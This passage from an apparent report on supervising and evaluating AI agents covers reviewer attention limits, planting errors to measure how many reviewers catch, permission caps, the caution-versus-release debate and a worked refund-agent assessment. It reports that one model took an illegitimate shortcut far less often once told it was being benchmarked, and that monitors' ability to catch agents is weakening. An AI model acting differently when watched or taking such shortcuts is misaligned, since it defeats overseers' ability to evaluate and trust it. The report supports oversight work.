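Asking people to approve more actions can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so it is safest to send only some actions for approval. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and nine of those ten are among the 20 that look riskiest. A reviewer who sees all 200 might catch 40% of the harmful ones, or four. The same reviewer, seeing only the 20, might catch 95% of the nine harmful ones among them, or between eight and nine.

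*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring supervision by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the supervisor catches. It also suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and not letting people approve work if they benefit from its approval. If supervisors catch 80% of planted errors, an evaluator can estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the number caught by 0.8. This estimate is too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

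### General-purpose agents

The same procedure works for a general-purpose AI agent, but the evidence covers less of what the agent will do. One model may both book travel and edit a payroll database, so there is no single T or K, and a good record on bookings is weak evidence that it will edit payroll safely. Permission should therefore cover one type of task with a particular set of tools. Updates are also frequent, and a new model may behave differently in situations where the old one had a long clean record.

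A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The evaluation then measures its behaviour in situations that look like tests, which is another form of covariate shift. If the model suspects a test in almost every case, the results show very little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

A model can look better than it is when it recognises that it is being tested. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) used a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was one quick experiment in one environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

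Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation substantially improved the results, while telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse. This fits the Fable result, because the added line stated the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than test behaviour.

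More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took recent conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write its own. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of undesirable answers with the rates after release. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

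This replay counts bad answers instead of disagreements, so it comes closer to measuring harm than an agreement score does. But it is still an open-loop test, because an older model's answers shaped the earlier conversation and the new model supplies only one response. The method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For an agent that makes 100 decisions per task, each equivalent to one message, a fault at that rate would affect up to one task in 2,000. That rate may be tolerable for drafting emails but not for running payroll.

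OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as separate sources of evidence. Using all three is sensible, but monitoring may become less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitoring usually means having a second model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let such monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Limits on spending and permissions don't depend on those properties or on whether the agent recognises a test, so they are especially valuable for agents that are harder to monitor.

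### The dispute over caution

Holding an agent back has drawbacks. Human drivers have about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so if Waymo's 68% reduction holds elsewhere, every million miles driven by people instead of Waymo means about 2.7 extra crashes. Caution can also keep the developer from learning how the agent should recover from its own mistakes, because more recordings of people don't provide that information in what Spencer and colleagues call the hard regime.

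However, early release puts other people at risk while the developer learns. Pedestrians don't agree to take part in a road test, and the people AISI's agents acted against had no part in its evaluation. No one knew at the start that Waymo's cars would crash less often than human drivers. A car with ten times the human crash rate would have caused 36 extra crashes per million miles.

The argument for early release is weakest where a simulator can supply the missing experience, a situation Spencer and colleagues themselves suspect is fairly common in practice. It is also weak where the developer can cap the harm, because a few hundred real tasks with a maximum loss of £50 each provide affordable data on the agent's own actions. The dispute is hardest to settle when one error can kill someone and no simulator is good enough. The people exposed to the risk, or a regulator acting for them, should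 then decide whether the likely benefit justifies it, since the developer gains from releasing the agent early and bears little of the harm.

### A completed assessment

A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle refund claims. Each claim takes about 100 clicks and keystrokes, and the agent matches the shop's staff on 99% of these actions. The shop proposes to let the agent refund up to £5,000 and delete customer accounts, which could cause at most £20,000 of harm per claim. Before testing, the shop decides to accept no more than £2 of expected harm per claim.

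The evaluator begins with recordings of 500 claims. Of these, 150 contain mismatches, so D is 30%, or 34% at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval. Multiplying 34% by £20,000 gives £6,800, and the evaluator refuses the request. Hiding the field that shows whether a colleague has already approved the claim hardly changes the agent's choices, so the agent does not seem to be copying the colleague's decision.

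The shop then has its payment provider cap refunds at £50 and removes the agent's permission to delete accounts. Correcting a mistake takes £10 of staff time, so the worst harm falls to £60. The upper limit on expected harm, estimated from the recordings, is now about £20, which is much lower than before but still ten times too high. The evaluator therefore tests the agent in a copy of the shop's system, then on real claims with a person approving each refund.

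| Evidence | Result | Harm per claim not ruled out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, full permissions | Mismatch in 150 of 500 claims | £6,800 | Refuse |
| Same recordings, new limits | Mismatch in 150 of 500 claims | £20 | Test in a closed loop |
| Closed-loop test on 1,000 claims | 12 wrong outcomes | £1.20 | Allow supervised action |
| 600 real claims under supervision | 6 errors caught | £1.85 | Allow limited unsupervised action |

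The last figure allows for errors that the reviewers missed. The evaluator slipped 60 claims with planted errors into the queue, and the reviewers caught 45, or 75%. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the six they found imply about eight in total, a rate of 1.3%. At the pessimistic end of both estimates, the error rate could be 3.1%, and 3.1% of £60 is £1.85.

The agent may now handle 200 claims a week alone, so even if every claim went wrong, the weekly loss would be £12,000. Staff check 100 of them at random. The agent returns to supervision if it makes five or more errors in that sample or ever tries to exceed the limits. A new version of the model starts again in the copied system. If the error rate stays at 1.3%, the check will raise a false alarm about one week in 100. If the rate jumps to 10%, the first week's check has a 98% chance of revealing it.

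The shop still wants the agent to handle large refunds and deletions. With £20,000 at stake, the £2 limit allows one serious error in 10,000 claims. Showing that the agent meets this limit would take about 30,000 such claims without a serious error, or almost three years at 200 claims a week. Until then, staff should decide those claims themselves instead of approving the agent's decisions, because the reviewers missed a quarter of the planted errors.
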